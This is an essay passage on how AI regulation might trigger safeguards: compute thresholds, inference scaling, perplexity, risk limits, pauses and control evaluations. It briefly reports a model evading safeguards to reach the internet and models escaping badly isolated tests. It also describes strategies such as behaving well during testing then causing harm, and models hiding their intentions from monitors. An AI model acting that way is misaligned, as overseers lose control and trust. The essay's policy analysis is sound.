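Training compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring official oversight of those above 10²².

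Companies have little room to argue about whether a model is over a training compute limit, so the dispute is about where the limit should be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" because it is an indirect measure of capability, which is only an indirect measure of risk. They would use it to decide which models need a closer look, but never to decide whether a company may go ahead.

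A developer can also stay under the limit and make up for some of the missing training by using more computing on each task. Ruiloba Portilla measured this trade-off during a fellowship at MIRI (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). To reach the same score on graduate-level science questions, models trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as many operations needed about 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the study's summary gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times.

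Either way, many attackers could afford the difference. If the same exchange rate applied to hacking, one of AISI's $10 attempts would cost $140 to $250 with the less-trained model, or less if its tokens were cheaper. The price would also fall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which would offset even a 25-fold difference in cost in about nine months. Estimates of this rate vary widely, but even the lowest, a factor of 27 a year, would offset that difference in about a year.

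This weakens a limit on training compute but doesn't make it useless, because someone with a model just under the limit can't reach every ability by using more tokens. In the same data, extra tokens eventually stopped helping, and models with more training did better at every token budget. Larger models also tended to gain more from extra tokens on harder tasks. On a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved five times as much per additional token as a smaller model released the same day and trained with about a ninth of the compute.

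A developer could also get around the limit in a more worrying way, by having a model work for a long time on difficult problems, training another model of about the same size on the best answers, and repeating the process. The evidence for this is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether companies do it, but finds that the falling cost of running models makes it increasingly practical.

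OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, suggests shared thresholds based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, is closer to ability than the amount of computing used in training. If a model typically gives the correct piece a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A more efficient way of training lowers perplexity without using more computing, so this measure would detect an improvement that a computing limit misses.

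But perplexity, like a computing limit, misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this and says that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a report by TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. A company could therefore dispute a rival's perplexity figure more easily than the rival's training compute.

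### Estimating the risk itself

Since every other measure is a substitute for risk, a regulator could limit risk directly. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For AI, a regulator might limit how much a model raises the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

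A limit of this kind would account for factors that capability thresholds leave out, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society could defend itself. It would also let developers treat different dangers consistently. Without one, a company could unknowingly set its biology and cyber thresholds at very different levels of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 20% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the company hasn't explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

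Airline regulators have decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable data on AI. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company could use the uncertainty to produce whatever estimate it wanted, with a "veneer of plausibility". To make it harder for anyone to aim for a particular overall estimate, they suggest having a different person assess each stage of an attack. For example, one person would estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a biological weapon, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

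Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Regulators have had far longer than AI companies to think about this, and their limits differ by a factor of 100,000. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, and relying on those thresholds for actual decisions. This would make it easier to question a company's choice of threshold, because the company would have to state how much risk the threshold was meant to allow. It would still be just as hard to tell whether a model had reached the threshold.

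### Waiting for an incident, or not waiting at all

Companies do act on incidents. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after a model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

If incidents were the trigger, people could still dispute their causes, as they did when models broke into real organizations from badly isolated tests. A bigger problem is that incidents come too late for the worst harms. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 97% chance of not happening in the next three, so a few quiet years are almost no evidence of safety. Incidents are more useful for hacking and for models that break out of their restrictions, because small failures are common there and come before large ones. This is much less true of biological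 weapons, where the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

A company or government could slow down without waiting for any trigger, which would avoid arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a lasting slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

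Amodei does support slowing down. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Fixed waiting periods like these are harder to dispute than a judgment about capability, although someone still has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier".

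Deciding when to end a pause also requires a test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. The restart therefore depends on the company's safeguards, regardless of the last model's capability scores.

### From inability to adequate safeguards

A stricter version of this idea would require developers to show, for every advanced model, that their safeguards are good enough whatever the model can do. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that once models can do dangerous things, the argument for releasing them has to change from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to the claim that it can't do them while people are watching it closely.

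Developers can test that claim by trying to get a model to answer forbidden requests, or by checking whether a second model notices when the first misbehaves. They can also run a control evaluation, in which testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. People play the part of a hostile model and propose strategies, such as behaving well during testing and causing harm later. The testers then check whether the model can carry out these strategies. Shlegeris compares this to how a bank assumes that some of its tellers are dishonest and makes it hard for any of them to steal.

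In early 2025, Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. Companies have since begun using them more. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. It wants the first of its proposed shared thresholds to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

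When a company needs safeguards only after someone has shown that its model is dangerous, it can go ahead if tests are inconclusive. Requiring the company to show that its safeguards work would make inconclusive tests a reason to hold the model back. The company can also study its safeguards more easily than its model's latent abilities, because it built the safeguards and can take them apart, fix them and test them again. And a general safeguard, such as keeping a model off the internet, may protect against abilities that nobody thought to test for.

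But testing safeguards raises a problem similar to elicitation. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers who find none may have missed one that works. Suppose one attack in 1,000 would get past Larch's filters. Testers who try 300 attacks at random would have a 74% chance of finding nothing. A criminal who tries 3,000 would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

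Some tests of safeguards are also capability tests. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment and reach the internet. If the models fail, the environment may be secure, or the testers may not have brought out the models' full ability. A control evaluation has the same weakness, since a model may use a strategy that its testers didn't anticipate. Monitoring could also fail if models stop writing down their intentions.

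Whatever the trigger, developers have to consider capability when deciding how strong the safeguards must be, because a filter that is good enough for a model with a beginner's knowledge of chemistry may be far too weak for one that can design new weapons. Requiring the strongest protections for every model would hold students training small models to the same standard as OpenAI, but if the standard depended on what a model could do, companies would go back to disputing their capability tests.

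The requirement also doesn't make the judge more independent. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" against catastrophic harm as a standard for the whole industry, without promising to produce one itself. They describe the company as effectively "grading its own homework", and it would still be judging its own work if it assessed safeguards instead of capabilities.

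### Combining triggers

Most of these measures suit some jobs better than others, so a rule can use several of them. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide which safeguards they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common arrangement that adds a further step, in which the developer assesses the remaining risk or writes a safety case after testing a model's capabilities and adding safeguards.

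How a developer combines the measures matters as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose a computing limit catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 50% of harmless ones, while capability tests catch 60% of dangerous models and flag 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results of combining them if their errors are independent.

| When safeguards apply | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
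|---|---|---|
| Only if a model is over the limit and the tests flag it | 54% | 2.5% |
| If either one flags the model | 96% | 52.5% |

Requiring both measures to flag a model gives a company two chances to avoid the safeguards. Requiring only one catches nearly every dangerous model but burdens more than half of the harmless ones. Under the rule *C* / (*C* + *L*), safeguards that impose little burden should apply if either measure flags a model, while a long pause might reasonably require both.

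A computing limit that only decides which models to test can be very low, because testing a model needlessly may cost only a few thousand dollars. A low limit would also leave developers less room to train a model just below it and make up the difference by having the model generate more tokens when it is used. Some dangerous models might still fall below the limit, so a good score on a cheap general test, or a serious incident, could also be grounds for testing a smaller model.

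Amodei's proposals for American law combine several of these measures. As UA.News describes them, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. The regulator would still have to decide what counted as too dangerous from the same ambiguous evidence, but unlike the company, it wouldn't lose sales by banning a model.
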